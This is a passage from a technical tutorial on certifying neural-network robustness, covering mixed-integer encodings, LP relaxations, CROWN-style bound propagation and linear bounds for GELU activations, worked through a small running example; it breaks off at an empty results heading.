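The fourth method writes all the regions into one optimisation problem and leaves the search to a general-purpose solver. It first needs pre-activation bounds for each neuron, numbers l and u such that the pre-activation a provably stays between l and u over the ball. If l ≥ 0, the neuron is always on and z = a. If u ≤ 0, it is always off and z = 0. A neuron with l < 0 < u is unstable, and Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, describe it with an extra variable δ and five conditions:

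z ≥ a, z ≥ 0, z ≤ a − l(1 − δ), z ≤ uδ, δ is 0 or 1.

Setting δ = 1 describes the neuron when it is on. The third condition becomes z ≤ a, which together with z ≥ a forces z = a, and since z ≥ 0, a can't be negative. The fourth condition becomes z ≤ u, which excludes nothing. Setting δ = 0 describes the neuron when it is off. The fourth condition becomes z ≤ 0, which together with z ≥ 0 forces z = 0, so the first condition, z ≥ a, requires a ≤ 0. The third condition becomes z ≤ a − l, which excludes nothing because a is never below l.

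Adding the equations a = Wz + b for each layer and the limits of the ball gives a mixed-integer linear program, a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. In the running example with ε = 0.4, both neurons have l = −0.6 and u = 1, and each of the four choices of (δ₁, δ₂) reproduces one row of the table above.

The bounds must be correct, or the program could exclude a real input and certify a false claim. For example, if we wrongly set l = −0.1, an input with a₁ = −0.5 would have to satisfy both z₁ ≤ −0.4 and z₁ ≥ 0 when the neuron is off, which is impossible. Bounds that are too wide don't exclude real inputs, but they slow the solver down. Tjeng and colleagues first compute rough bounds by adding up the largest and smallest possible contribution of each term. They solve linear programs for tighter bounds only where the rough ones leave the neuron's state undecided. On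 one MNIST network, computing the bounds over all valid images instead of over the ball raised the average time to solve the main program from 0.08 to 56 seconds.

The solver rarely has to try every combination of δ's. It fixes some of them and lets the others take any value from 0 to 1, which gives a linear program whose minimum is a lower bound for every way of setting the others to 0 or 1. If that bound is positive, the solver can discard all those combinations. This is a form of branch and bound, and it can stop as soon as the bounds for all remaining cases are positive or it finds a counterexample. On the same MNIST network at ε = 0.1, the solver explored a median of zero cases because it had decided robustness before any branching.

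The largest network that Tjeng and colleagues verified had 107,496 ReLU neurons, far more than any exact method had handled before. At ε = 8/255, the solver ran out of time on only 0.31% of the CIFAR-10 test images. But this network was trained with a procedure designed to make proofs easier, and it misclassified 73% of the unaltered test images. Training greatly affects how hard a network is to verify. Two of their MNIST networks shared an architecture with 4,804 neurons. The one trained for provable robustness had an average of 121 possibly unstable neurons per image at ε = 0.1, and verification took 3.5 seconds. The other, trained on adversarial examples, had 546 and took 136 seconds. A third network, also trained for provable robustness, was ten times larger, but only 312 of its 48,064 neurons were possibly unstable.

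The exact answers also show how much an attack can miss. For one MNIST classifier at ε = 0.4, projected gradient descent found a misclassified point in the ball for 39% of test images, but such a point existed for 49%.

### How hard the problem can become

All four searches can take exponential time, and probably every exact method can. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reluplex* that deciding whether a ReLU network has an input that satisfies given linear conditions on its inputs and outputs is NP-complete. Their proof turns a logic problem called 3-SAT into a question about a network. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "p or not q or r", and the problem is to decide whether some assignment of true and false to the variables makes every clause true. Nobody knows an algorithm that solves 3-SAT in polynomial time for all formulas, and most computer scientists believe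 none exists.

The network has one input per variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false. "Not q" is then 1 − q. If the three parts of a clause have values s₁, s₂ and s₃, the neuron

ReLU(1 − s₁ − s₂ − s₃)

outputs 0 when at least one part is true and 1 when all three are false. Adding up these neurons counts the false clauses.

The network's inputs can also take values between 0 and 1, which would make the encoding incorrect. With every input at ½, each clause has s₁ + s₂ + s₃ = 1.5 and so counts as true, even if no Boolean assignment satisfies the formula. Katz and colleagues add a component to the network to force each input close to 0 or 1, but the printed version fails because its output at x = ½ is 0, which their condition allows. The theorem is still true because x − ReLU(2x − 1) can be used instead. For x between 0 and 1, this expression equals the smaller of x and 1 − x, which is zero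 only when x is exactly 0 or 1.

We can now write the whole formula as a margin:

m = (sum of ReLU(1 − s₁ − s₂ − s₃) over all clauses) + (sum of x − ReLU(2x − 1) over all variables).

No term is negative in the ball of radius ½ around the point where every input is ½, so within this ball m is zero exactly at the assignments that satisfy the formula and positive everywhere else. The prediction at the centre is therefore stable if and only if the formula can't be satisfied. A verifier that could decide every such case in polynomial time, even if only for networks with one hidden layer, would also solve 3-SAT in polynomial time.

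The theorem concerns the worst case, so many instances can still be easy. If few neurons are unstable, there are few activation patterns to check. If none are unstable, no search is needed, and the smallest margin is the margin at the centre minus ε times the sum of the absolute values of the entries of g. In the 3-SAT network, by contrast, the neuron ReLU(2x − 1) is unstable for every variable.

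For a fixed network, shrinking the ball never increases the number of neurons that switch inside it. But a small ε does not make the problem easy for every network. If we divide the first layer's weights by 2ε and adjust the biases, we can encode the same 3-SAT formula in a ball of radius ε.

Katz and colleagues did not expect their solver, Reluplex, to meet the worst case often. During its search, it lets a neuron's output temporarily differ from the ReLU of its pre-activation. It repairs these violations one by one, and splits a neuron into its on and off cases only after repeated repairs fail. They used it to prove several properties of the ACAS Xu networks, including that a network never outputs "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is close and on a collision course. Tjeng and colleagues later found their mixed-integer method 100 to 1,000 times faster than Reluplex on small MNIST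 networks.

Verification time also depends on the number of inputs. The 3-SAT network needs one input per variable, so longer formulas require more inputs. *Bounding the Complexity of Formally Verifying Neural Networks* shows that for networks with one hidden layer and a fixed number of inputs, verification time grows only polynomially with the number of neurons. Its algorithm lists all the regions and solves one linear program per region for each condition on the output. But the degree of the polynomial increases with the number of inputs, so this result is more useful for a controller with five inputs than for a classifier of 784-pixel images.

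## How does a single linear program cover the whole ball?

The mixed-integer program can take exponential time because every δ must be 0 or 1. If we instead let every δ take any value from 0 to 1, a single linear program covers the whole ball, with no cases to search. The points that satisfy its constraints form the relaxation polytope.

### From two cases to a triangle

For an unstable neuron with bounds l < 0 < u, the conditions are now

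z ≥ a, z ≥ 0, z ≤ a − l(1 − δ), z ≤ uδ, 0 ≤ δ ≤ 1.

We want to know which pairs (a, z) satisfy them for at least one δ. The fourth condition requires δ ≥ z/u, and rearranging the third gives δ ≤ (a − l − z)/(−l). A suitable δ exists only if

z/u ≤ (a − l − z)/(−l).

Multiplying both sides by u and by −l, which are both positive, and collecting the z terms gives z(u − l) ≤ u(a − l). The limits 0 and 1 on δ exclude nothing further, so δ drops out and three inequalities remain:

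z ≥ 0, z ≥ a, z ≤ u(a − l)/(u − l).

If we plot z against a, the constraints enclose a triangle with corners (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u). Its two lower sides are the ReLU, and its upper side is the line between the ReLU's values at l and u. Ehlers (2017) introduced this triangle for verification in *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks*. According to *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019), some mixed-integer solvers also use it for neurons whose state is still undetermined.

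The triangle is the smallest convex set that contains the ReLU's graph between l and u, because all three of its corners lie on the graph. Its three inequalities also keep a between l and u. If a were below l, the upper line would be below 0, and if a were above u, the upper line would be below a. In both cases, no z would satisfy all three inequalities.

Stable neurons need no triangle, because z = a or z = 0 already describes them exactly.

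In the running example with ε = 0.4, both neurons have l = −0.6 and u = 1, so the upper line is z ≤ 0.625a + 0.375. At a = 0, the ReLU outputs 0, but the triangle allows any value from 0 to 0.375.

### The full program

The program's variables are the input coordinates and the values a and z of every neuron. With p as the centre of the ball, y as the predicted class and j as one rival, the program is:

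minimise f_y − f_j

subject to

pᵢ − ε ≤ xᵢ ≤ pᵢ + ε for every input coordinate i,

a = Wz + b for every layer (with x in place of z for the first, and the logits f as the a of the last),

z = a for every neuron with l ≥ 0,

z = 0 for every neuron with u ≤ 0,

z ≥ 0, z ≥ a and z ≤ u(a − l)/(u − l) for every unstable neuron.

The method solves one such program for each rival class. Each unstable neuron adds three inequalities, so k unstable neurons add 3k inequalities to each program, whereas the region-by-region method may have to solve 2^k programs. Only the constraints on z depend on the activation function, so a GELU network uses the same program with different envelopes.

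A positive minimum for every rival is a certificate, and the proof is short:

1. Take any input in the ball and run the network on it. The resulting values of x, a and z satisfy every constraint, because each a really does lie between its l and u.
2. The margin at this input is therefore the objective at a point of the polytope, so it is at least the minimum.
3. If the minimum is positive, so is the margin. This holds for every input in the ball and every rival, so the prediction is stable.

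When no neuron is unstable, the polytope contains only activations the network can produce, so the linear program's minimum equals the network's true minimum over the ball. Otherwise, the program's minimum can be lower.

The running example shows by how much. Once ε exceeds 0.1, both neurons are unstable, with l = 0.2 − 2ε and u = 0.2 + 2ε. The margin is 1.4 − z₁ − z₂, so the minimum makes both outputs as large as their triangles allow. Since a₁ + a₂ = 2x₁ + 0.4 and u − l = 4ε, adding the two upper lines gives

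z₁ + z₂ ≤ u(2x₁ + 4ε)/(4ε).

The right-hand side is largest at x₁ = ε, where it equals 1.5u = 0.3 + 3ε. The program's minimum is therefore 1.1 − 3ε, which is positive for ε below about 0.367, while the true robust radius is 0.5.

At ε = 0.4, the program returns −0.1, although the true minimum is 0.2. One point where it reaches −0.1 has the input (0.4, 0) and both outputs equal to 0.75, but the real network computes 0.6 for both at that input. This point is in the polytope but not on the network's graph, so the result neither proves nor refutes robustness at this ε.

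### Where the pre-activation bounds come from

We need l and u for every neuron before we can write down the triangles. The fastest way to get them is interval arithmetic, which keeps a lower and an upper limit for each value and passes them through the network. To get the largest possible pre-activation, we multiply each positive weight by the upper limit of its input and each negative weight by the lower limit, then add the products and the bias. Swapping the limits gives the smallest. ReLU then turns the limits l and u into max(0, l) and max(0, u). This takes about as much computation as running the network twice.

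In the first layer, interval arithmetic gives the exact range of each pre-activation, because the input coordinates vary independently within the ball. In later layers it usually doesn't, because it treats the neurons as independent, although they all depend on the same input. At ε = 0.4, each hidden output in the running example can be as large as 1, so interval arithmetic bounds the margin below by 1.4 − 1 − 1 = −0.6. But the first output reaches 1 only at (0.4, 0.4) and the second only at (0.4, −0.4), so they can't both be 1. The linear program accounts for this because it keeps x₁ and x₂ as variables.

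For ε between 0.1 and 0.5, the three lower bounds on the margin in the running example are:

| Method | Lower bound on the margin | At ε = 0.4 | Proves robustness for ε below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | 1 − 4ε | −0.6 | 0.25 |
| Linear program with triangles | 1.1 − 3ε | −0.1 | about 0.367 |
| Region by region (exact) | 1 − 2ε | 0.2 | 0.5 |

Loose bounds matter more in a deep network, because each layer's bounds determine the envelopes from which we compute the next layer's bounds. Suppose we again add a third neuron in a second hidden layer, with m as its pre-activation, and set ε = 0.3. Interval arithmetic gives m a lower bound of −0.2, so the neuron counts as unstable and gets a triangle. The linear program gives m a lower bound of 0.2, which proves that the neuron is always on, so we can write z = a with no loss. With the interval bounds, any further layers would have to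 allow for outputs that this neuron never produces, which would enlarge their triangles.

Wong and Kolter give an example using a network with random weights, two inputs and four hidden layers of 100 neurons, and a ball with ε = 0.05. The true range of the first output was 1.81 to 1.85. Their relaxation gave a range close to this, while interval arithmetic gave −11.68 to 13.47.

The most compute-intensive option is to solve two linear programs per neuron, one minimising its pre-activation and one maximising it. We go through the layers in order, since each program needs the triangles of all earlier layers. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) did this for networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10. The experiments took more than 22 CPU-years in total. Salman, Yang and colleagues could spread the work over a cluster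 of 1,000 machines because the programs within a layer don't depend on one another.

Ehlers starts with bounds from interval arithmetic and then tightens them with linear programs, repeating this for as long as the bounds improve. He also adds a constraint that the input must be a counterexample. The resulting bounds only have to hold at counterexamples, not over the whole ball, so they can be much tighter.

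This settles the running example at ε = 0.4. The added constraint is m ≤ 0, or z₁ + z₂ ≥ 1.4. The upper lines limit z₁ + z₂ to 1.25x₁ + 1, so x₁ must be at least 0.32. Both pre-activations are then at least 0.32 − 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.12, so both neurons are on and the margin is exactly 1 − 2x₁, which is at least 0.2 in this ball. That contradicts m ≤ 0, so there is no counterexample. The first program returned −0.1, but a second round with better bounds proves the prediction stable.

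### A valid bound without a solver

Even when l and u are known, the linear program has as many variables as the network has neurons, and it must be solved for every image and every rival class. Wong and Kolter considered this impractical, so they used the dual of the program instead.

We can see what a dual is by proving the bound of −0.1 by hand. At ε = 0.4, the constraints include

z₁ ≤ 0.625a₁ + 0.375, z₂ ≤ 0.625a₂ + 0.375, x₁ ≤ 0.4.

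Adding the first two inequalities and substituting a₁ + a₂ = 2x₁ + 0.4 gives z₁ + z₂ ≤ 1.25x₁ + 1. Adding 1.25 times the third gives z₁ + z₂ ≤ 1.5, so m ≥ −0.1. The proof consists of the multipliers 1, 1 and 1.25. Anyone can check it by adding up the inequalities with these multipliers, without knowing how we found them.

The dual problem is to find the multipliers that prove the highest lower bound. Multipliers for inequalities can't be negative, and the variables must cancel, leaving only a number. Any multipliers that meet these conditions are a feasible point of the dual and prove a valid bound, even if it isn't the best one. If a linear program has a finite minimum, the best dual bound equals that minimum. We can stop at any feasible point of the dual and still have a proof, whereas a solver that stops early on the original program may have found only a point whose value is too high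 to be a lower bound.

Wong and Kolter's main observation is that one backward pass through the network finds a feasible dual point. We start with the coefficients of the last hidden layer's outputs in the margin and replace each output z with an expression in its pre-activation a:

- If the neuron is always on, z = a and the coefficient stays the same. If it is always off, the coefficient becomes 0.
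- If the neuron is unstable and its coefficient is negative, a large z would lower the margin, so we use the upper line. This multiplies the coefficient by u/(u − l) and adds a constant.
- If the neuron is unstable and its coefficient is positive, a small z would lower the margin, so we need a lower line. The triangle has two, z ≥ 0 and z ≥ a. Mixing them in proportions 1 − α and α gives z ≥ αa, for any α from 0 to 1, and multiplies the coefficient by α.

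We then replace each a with Wz + b, which gives coefficients for the previous layer's outputs, and repeat until we reach the input. The result is a lower bound of the form g·x + h. Its minimum over the ball is g·p + h − ε(|g₁| + |g₂| + …), which we can compute without optimisation.

In the running example, both coefficients start at −1 and become −0.625, and each neuron adds a constant of −0.375. Substituting the formulas for a₁ and a₂ gives m ≥ 0.4 − 1.25x₁. The smallest value of this bound over the ball is 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1, the same as the linear program's answer.

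The pass closely resembles backpropagation, the computation that produces gradients during training. It also supplies l and u. Starting from a single neuron's pre-activation instead of the margin gives a lower bound on that pre-activation, and starting from its negative gives the upper bound. Wong and Kolter compute the bounds for the whole network this way, one layer at a time. They call this the worst-scaling part of their method, because it needs a separate pass for each unstable neuron and each input coordinate.

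They fix α at u/(u − l) for every unstable neuron, which makes the lower line parallel to the upper one. The gap between their result and the exact solution of the linear program was very small for a classifier they trained to have good bounds, and larger for ordinary and random networks.

The bounds were fast enough to compute during training, so Wong and Kolter trained networks to improve them. For an MNIST classifier trained this way, the method certified correct classifications at ε = 0.1 for all but 5.82% of test images. It could not certify any images for a network with the same architecture and ordinary training.

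### One line above and one line below

*Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) reached nearly the same computation without mentioning duality. Its method, CROWN, gives each neuron one upper and one lower line and substitutes them backwards from the output to the input, using the sign of each coefficient to choose between the lines. This is the standard form of bound propagation. Salman and colleagues later showed that Wong and Kolter's backward pass becomes CROWN with suitable choices of α. They place DeepPoly, another widely used method, in the same family because it also lets the lower line's slope differ from the upper line's.

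An earlier method, Fast-Lin, used parallel lines, as Wong and Kolter do. CROWN chooses the lower line's slope separately for each unstable neuron. If u ≥ |l|, the lower line is z ≥ a, and otherwise it is z ≥ 0. The line z ≥ a leaves a gap of area l²/2 below the ReLU where a < 0, while z ≥ 0 leaves a gap of area u²/2 where a > 0, so this rule gives the smaller gap.

On an MNIST network with four layers of 1,024 neurons, this choice raised the average certified ℓ∞ radius from 0.0082 to 0.0100, a gain of 21%. On a seven-layer CIFAR-10 network, the gain was 26%. CROWN took about 4 seconds per image on the MNIST network and 17 on the CIFAR-10 network, using a single CPU thread. The certified radii are small, though. The CIFAR-10 radius is 0.0017, far below the 8/255 (about 0.031) at which Tjeng and colleagues verified their specially trained network.

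Choosing the smallest gap for each neuron doesn't always give the best bound for the network. In the running example, the lower bound on the margin uses only upper lines, so the slope of the lower lines makes no difference. But if the margin feeds into a third neuron, we also need an upper bound on it, which uses the lower lines. At ε = 0.4, we have u = 1 and |l| = 0.6, so CROWN picks z ≥ a for both neurons. This gives m ≤ 1.4 − a₁ − a₂ = 1 − 2x₁, which is at most 1.8 over the ball. The other choice, z ≥ 0, gives m ≤ 1.4, which is exact. *Shifting-based Optimizable Linear Relaxations for General Activation Functions* (2026) also notes that the best lines for one neuron may not give the best bound on the output.

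### Optimising the slopes

Every slope from 0 to 1 gives a valid bound, so we can search for the one that gives the tightest bound. *Fast and Complete* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020; not the group that walked between regions) treats the α of each unstable neuron as an adjustable parameter. The method, now known as α-CROWN, computes how the bound changes with each α, takes a small step in the direction that improves the bound, and resets any α that has left the range from 0 to 1. In the example above, giving both neurons the same α yields m ≤ 1.4 + 0.4α, so the steps would lower α from 1 to 0 and the bound from 1.8 to 1.4.

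If l and u are fixed, optimising the α's can at best match the linear program, because they are the multipliers of its dual in another form. Any fixed rule for the slopes, such as CROWN's, can give looser bounds. This explains why Li and colleagues rank bound propagation and the dual below linear programming in tightness when all three use the same l and u, a ranking that holds for unoptimised slopes.

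But l and u need not stay fixed. Bound propagation computes them too, so changing the slopes in earlier layers can change l and u and tighten the triangles. A linear program can't do this, because treating l and u as variables would make its constraints nonlinear. In a test by Xu and colleagues, α-CROWN's bound started much looser than that of a linear program built from the initial l and u, but soon became tighter. When they built a new linear program from the improved l and u, its bound was again slightly tighter than α-CROWN's. So α-CROWN gives a tighter bound than a linear program only if that program uses worse pre-activation bounds, as most verifiers did at the time, according to Xu and colleagues.

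### Why bound propagation replaced the solver

Bound propagation consists mostly of matrix multiplications, which GPUs do fast, and it can process hundreds of problems in one batch. Standard linear-programming solvers run on CPUs and gain little from a GPU. Xu and colleagues estimate that optimising the slopes on a GPU is ten to a hundred times faster than solving the linear program.

The difference matters most in branch and bound, which needs a new bound for every case it creates. Xu and colleagues compared their verifier with BaBSR, which solves a linear program for each case and chooses which neurons to split by essentially the same rule. On the deepest of their three CIFAR-10 networks, their verifier took 82 seconds on average, compared with 2,855 for BaBSR, and left 1.6% of problems unsolved after an hour, compared with 54%. On the widest, it examined roughly a thousand times as many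 cases per second, averaging about 53,000 cases in 375 seconds, compared with 455 in 3,326 seconds for BaBSR.

Part of this gain comes from the hardware rather than from CROWN-style bounds. Another verifier in the comparison also ran on a GPU without a linear-programming solver, but computed its bounds by a different method. It took 230 seconds on the deepest network, and about as long as α-CROWN on the hardest problems for the smallest network.

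After a split, however, the linear program can give a tighter bound than bound propagation, even when the slopes are optimised. In the running example at ε = 0.4, the margin is 1.2 − x₁ − x₂ when neuron 1 is on and neuron 2 is off. Bound propagation minimises this over the whole ball and gets 0.4, at (0.4, 0.4). But neuron 2 is on there, so that point is outside this case. The linear program includes the constraint a₂ ≤ 0 and returns the correct minimum, 0.6.

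Both answers are positive here, but sometimes the difference between them determines whether verification succeeds. Xu and colleagues prove that branch and bound with these bounds alone is incomplete, even after splitting every neuron, because it can't rule out activation patterns that no input produces. Their verifier therefore still calls a linear-programming solver when the bounds can't settle a case.

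Wang, Zhang and Xu (2021), in *Beta-CROWN*, build the split constraints into bound propagation with one extra multiplier, β ≥ 0, for each split. In the case above, a₂ is never positive, so adding βa₂ to the margin can only lower it, and the result is still a valid lower bound:

m ≥ 1.2 − x₁ − x₂ + β(x₁ − x₂ + 0.2).

For β between 0 and 1, the minimum of the right-hand side over the ball is 0.4 + 0.2β. At β = 1 this is 0.6, the linear program's answer. Wang and colleagues optimise the β's together with the slopes and report that their method runs up to a thousand times as fast as branch and bound with linear programs.

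## How can GELU be written as linear inequalities?

In a GELU network, the inequalities relating each neuron's output z to its pre-activation a must enclose the GELU curve for a between l and u. Whether a line lies above or below the curve depends on how the curve bends.

### Chords and tangents

GELU's second derivative, φ(a)(2 − a²), is positive between −√2 and √2 (about ±1.41) and negative outside that interval, so the curve is convex in the middle and concave on both sides. Its slope is close to 0 far to the left and falls to about −0.13 at −√2. The slope then rises, passing 0 at the curve's lowest point and 0.5 at a = 0, and reaches about 1.13 at √2. Beyond that, it falls towards 1.

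The chord joins the points of the curve at l and u, and a tangent touches the curve at one point with the same slope. On a convex stretch, the chord lies above the curve and every tangent lies below it, and the reverse is true on a concave stretch. This explains the first two rows of the table, and the rest of this part explains the other two.

| Range from l to u | Upper line | Lower line |
|---|---|---|
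| Inside −√2 to √2 | chord | any tangent |
| Entirely above √2 or entirely below −√2 | any tangent | chord |
| l below 0 and u above 0 | chord | a tangent that stays below the curve at both ends |
| On one side of 0, with √2 or −√2 inside | chord or tangent, depending on l and u | chord or tangent, depending on l and u |

The third row is the GELU counterpart of an unstable ReLU neuron. The range may extend into one or both of the concave stretches, so it isn't obvious that the chord stays above the curve. We can prove that it does by comparing slopes. The gap is the chord's height above the curve. It is zero at l and u, and we want to show that it is never negative in between.

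1. The chord's slope is between 0 and 1. Since Φ(a) is a probability, aΦ(a) lies between 0 and a. So GELU(u) is between 0 and u, GELU(l) is between l and 0, and the rise from l to u is positive but less than u − l.
2. To the right of √2, GELU's slope falls towards 1 without reaching it, so the curve is steeper than the chord. If the range extends that far, the gap shrinks all the way to u. It is zero at u, so it is positive before u.
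3. To the left of −√2, GELU's slope is negative, while the chord's is positive. If the range extends that far, the gap grows from zero at l.
4. On the part of the range between −√2 and √2, the gap is a straight line minus a convex function, which is concave. Steps 2 and 3 show that it is not negative at either end of this part, and a concave function that is not negative at the ends of an interval is not negative inside it.

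The proof relies on the range containing zero. Between 0.2 and 3, for example, the chord is about 0.097 above GELU at a = 1 but about 0.003 below it at a = 2.5, so it is not a valid bound on either side. We can use tangents for both bounds instead. A tangent at any point from about 2.61 to 3 stays above the curve over the whole range, and a tangent at any point from 0.2 to about 0.98 stays below it.

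The lower line in the third row is a tangent to the convex part of the curve, and we only need to check that it does not rise above the curve at l and u. On a concave stretch, the curve minus the tangent is concave, so if it is nonnegative at both ends, it is nonnegative in between. For l = −3 and u = 3, the tangent can touch the curve anywhere from about −0.98 to 0.98.

### How much the chord loses

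Linear inequalities can describe a stable ReLU neuron exactly, but they can only approximate a GELU neuron. With ε = 0.05, the linear program is exact for the ReLU version of the running example. In the GELU version, the pre-activations range from 0.1 to 0.3, and the chord gives a lower bound of 1.095 on the margin, slightly below the true minimum of 1.099.

The loss is small because the range is narrow. A chord differs from its curve by at most Mw²/8, where w is the width of the range and M is the largest absolute value of the second derivative on it. For GELU, M is at most 2φ(0), or about 0.80, so the difference is at most about w²/10. Halving the range divides this limit by four, so tight pre-activation bounds matter even for neurons whose sign is already known.

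### The running example with GELU

At ε = 0.4, both pre-activations range from −0.6 to 1. GELU is about −0.1646 at −0.6 and 0.8413 at 1, so the chord is

z ≤ 0.6287a + 0.2127.

As with ReLU, only the upper lines matter for the smallest margin. Adding the two chords and using a₁ + a₂ = 2x₁ + 0.4 gives

z₁ + z₂ ≤ 1.2574x₁ + 0.6768,

which is at most 1.180 because x₁ ≤ 0.4. The margin is therefore at least 0.220, and the prediction is stable.

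We can also find the true minimum margin here without a search. Both pre-activations stay in the range where GELU is convex, so z₁ + z₂ is a convex function of the input. It is therefore largest at a corner of the square, where the margin is smallest. At (0.4, 0.4) the pre-activations are 1 and 0.2, and the margin is 1.4 − 0.8413 − 0.1159 = 0.443. The corner (0.4, −0.4) gives the same value, and the margin at the other two corners is above 1.4.

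The same steps for ε = 0.5 give the second row below.

| ε | l and u | Upper line | Lower bound on the margin | True minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | −0.6 and 1 | 0.6287a + 0.2127 | 0.220 | 0.443 |
| 0.5 | −0.8 and 1.2 | 0.6157a + 0.3231 | −0.108 | 0.222 |

At ε = 0.5 the linear program is inconclusive, although the prediction is stable. At the corner (0.5, 0.5), all of the loss comes from the second neuron. The first neuron's pre-activation is 1.2, the end of its range, where the chord touches the curve. The second neuron's pre-activation is 0.2, where the chord allows an output of 0.446 but GELU gives 0.116. This difference of 0.330 is the entire gap between −0.108 and 0.222.

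The chords certify this network for ε up to about 0.467, while its true robust radius is about 0.599. For the ReLU version, the figures were 0.367 and 0.5. Both radii are larger with GELU because GELU is never larger than ReLU and this margin subtracts both outputs. If the margin added them instead, the radii could be smaller with GELU.

### Several tangents or one

The lower lines matter when we need an upper bound on m. Three inequalities describe a ReLU's triangle exactly, but the smallest convex set containing GELU's graph has a curved lower side, so any finite number of tangents leaves some space between the lines and the curve.

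A linear-programming solver can use any number of tangents. On the range from −0.6 to 1, a single tangent at the midpoint, 0.2, is up to 0.246 below the curve. Adding tangents at both ends reduces the largest distance to 0.057. But the upper bound on m at ε = 0.4 falls only from 1.694 to 1.670, because it depends on how close the lines are to the curve at one particular point. The true maximum is 1.568, at the input (−0.4, 0), where both pre-activations are −0.2.

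Bound propagation can use only one of these lines at a time. According to *Shifting-based Optimizable Linear Relaxations for General Activation Functions*, the backward pass gives the same bound as a solver if every neuron has exactly one upper and one lower line and some mild conditions hold.

One line is enough if it has the right slope. Moving the single tangent from 0.2 to −0.2 gives an upper bound of 1.568, which is tighter than the solver's bound with three tangents in other places. When a solver combines several lower lines, it in effect averages them into one line, and the tangent with the same slope as that average is at least as high. So for fixed l and u, the best single tangent is as good as any collection of tangents. Finding it for thousands of neurons at once is difficult, and verifiers do this by improving the slopes step by step, as with ReLU.

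### Three ways to find the lines

*Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (Shi, Jin and colleagues, 2024) derives lines for GELU by hand for the verifier GenBaB, which also splits neurons' ranges into smaller ones. When l < 0 < u, the upper line is the chord and the lower line is a tangent with an adjustable touching point. A binary search finds the limits of this point, where the tangent passes through an endpoint of the curve. For ranges on one side of zero, GenBaB treats GELU like the sigmoid and other S-shaped functions, since each side of GELU also has one convex and one concave stretch.

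The experiments used three GELU networks for CIFAR-10 at ε = 1/255, with four layers of 100, 200 or 500 neurons. Each network was tested on 100 images for which bound propagation with fixed lines had failed and an attack had found no counterexample. Adjusting the lines, without splitting any ranges, certified 44, 33 and 27 of these images, respectively.

Deriving such lines takes work for every new activation function. Before GELU had its own lines, a general tool called AutoLiRPA could handle it by breaking its formula into simpler operations and bounding each one separately. *LinSyn* (Paulsen and Wang, 2022) explains why this is imprecise, using Swish, a similar function that multiplies a by a sigmoid of a. Both factors depend on the same a, but the tool partly loses this connection when it replaces the sigmoid with linear bounds, so it must allow for combinations of values that never occur.

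LinSyn instead bounds the whole function. It first samples points on the curve and solves a small linear program for the line that fits them most closely, measured by the area under the line. This line may cut through the curve between samples, so LinSyn then estimates how far the line has to move and uses a solver called dReal to prove that the moved line is a valid bound. If the proof fails, LinSyn moves the line by another 0.000001 and tries again.

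For the lower line in the running example, we might sample a = −0.6, −0.2, 0.2, 0.6 and 1. The area under a straight line equals the width of the range times the line's height at the midpoint, so the fit maximizes the line's height at a = 0.2. One solution is z ≥ 0.5a + 0.0159, which is on or below the curve at all five samples. But at a = 0 it requires an output of at least 0.0159, and GELU(0) is 0. Moving the line down by 0.0159 gives z ≥ 0.5a, the tangent at zero. LinSyn also adds a tiny safety margin.

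On a GELU network for MNIST at ε = 8/255, Paulsen and Wang certified 72% of the correctly classified images with LinSyn and 1% with AutoLiRPA's decomposition. On a CIFAR-10 network at ε = 1/255, they certified 31% with LinSyn and 0% with the decomposition. LinSyn took 814 seconds on MNIST, compared with 359 for the decomposition. On CIFAR-10, the two methods took about the same time.

LinSyn's weakness is that every new slope needs a new proof, which makes it too slow for adjusting slopes repeatedly. The method in *Shifting-based Optimizable Linear Relaxations for General Activation Functions*, called SLiR, avoids this by treating the slope as given and computing the offset that makes the line valid. For a slope s, the upper and lower lines are

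z ≤ sa + (the largest value of GELU(t) − st for t between l and u),

z ≥ sa + (the smallest value of GELU(t) − st for t between l and u).

Every slope now gives a valid line, so an optimiser can change the slope freely. With s = 0.5 in the running example, the smallest value is 0, at t = 0, which again gives z ≥ 0.5a. The largest is 0.341, at t = 1, which gives z ≤ 0.5a + 0.341. This upper bound is looser than the chord, because the line meets the chord at a = 1 and lies above it elsewhere in the range.

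SLiR therefore restricts each slope to values that can give a tight line. For a ReLU's lower line, these are always the slopes from 0 to 1, but for GELU they depend on l and u. In the running example, the lower line's slope can be anything from 0.074 to 1.083, which are the curve's slopes at the two ends. The upper line's only useful slope is that of the chord. The same is true for every range that contains zero, so for these neurons SLiR and GenBaB choose from essentially the same lines.

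### Straight pieces and their errors

To compute SLiR's offset, we need the points where GELU's slope equals s. The sigmoid has a formula for these points, but for GELU we must solve Φ(t) + tφ(t) = s, which has no closed-form solution. SLiR therefore approximates the curve with connected line segments before it begins optimising. With this approximation, the largest and smallest values of GELU(t) − st always occur at the end of a segment, so finding them takes only a few evaluations.

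A robustness proof for an approximation of a network does not necessarily hold for the network itself. Suppose we replace GELU in the running example with the largest of its tangents at −1, 0 and 1, and set ε = 0.605. The replacement network is piecewise linear, so we could check it region by region, as for ReLU, and find a smallest margin of about 0.014. This would not certify the GELU network, which has a margin of about −0.014 at the corner (0.605, 0.605) and a true robust radius of 0.599.

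An error bound prevents this mistake. On this range, the replacement is never above GELU and at most 0.067 below it, so replacing both neurons can raise the margin by at most 0.134. Subtracting 0.134 from 0.014 gives a negative number, so we correctly get no certificate. In a deeper network, later weights can enlarge the errors from earlier layers, so it is simpler to include each error in the neuron's envelope and use bound propagation to carry it to the output.

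SLiR does the latter. It moves each straight piece up until it is provably above GELU, and moves a copy down until it is provably below. The proof needs only a Lipschitz constant, which limits how steep the function can be and is about 1.13 for GELU. Given the curve's height at two sample points, we can use this constant to bound how high the curve could rise between them. SLiR adds a sample where the possible rise is greatest, and repeats until the remaining uncertainty is at most 0.0001 or it has done this 1,000 times. Stopping early loosens the envelope but keeps it valid, because the bound holds at every stage.

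### Results for GELU networks

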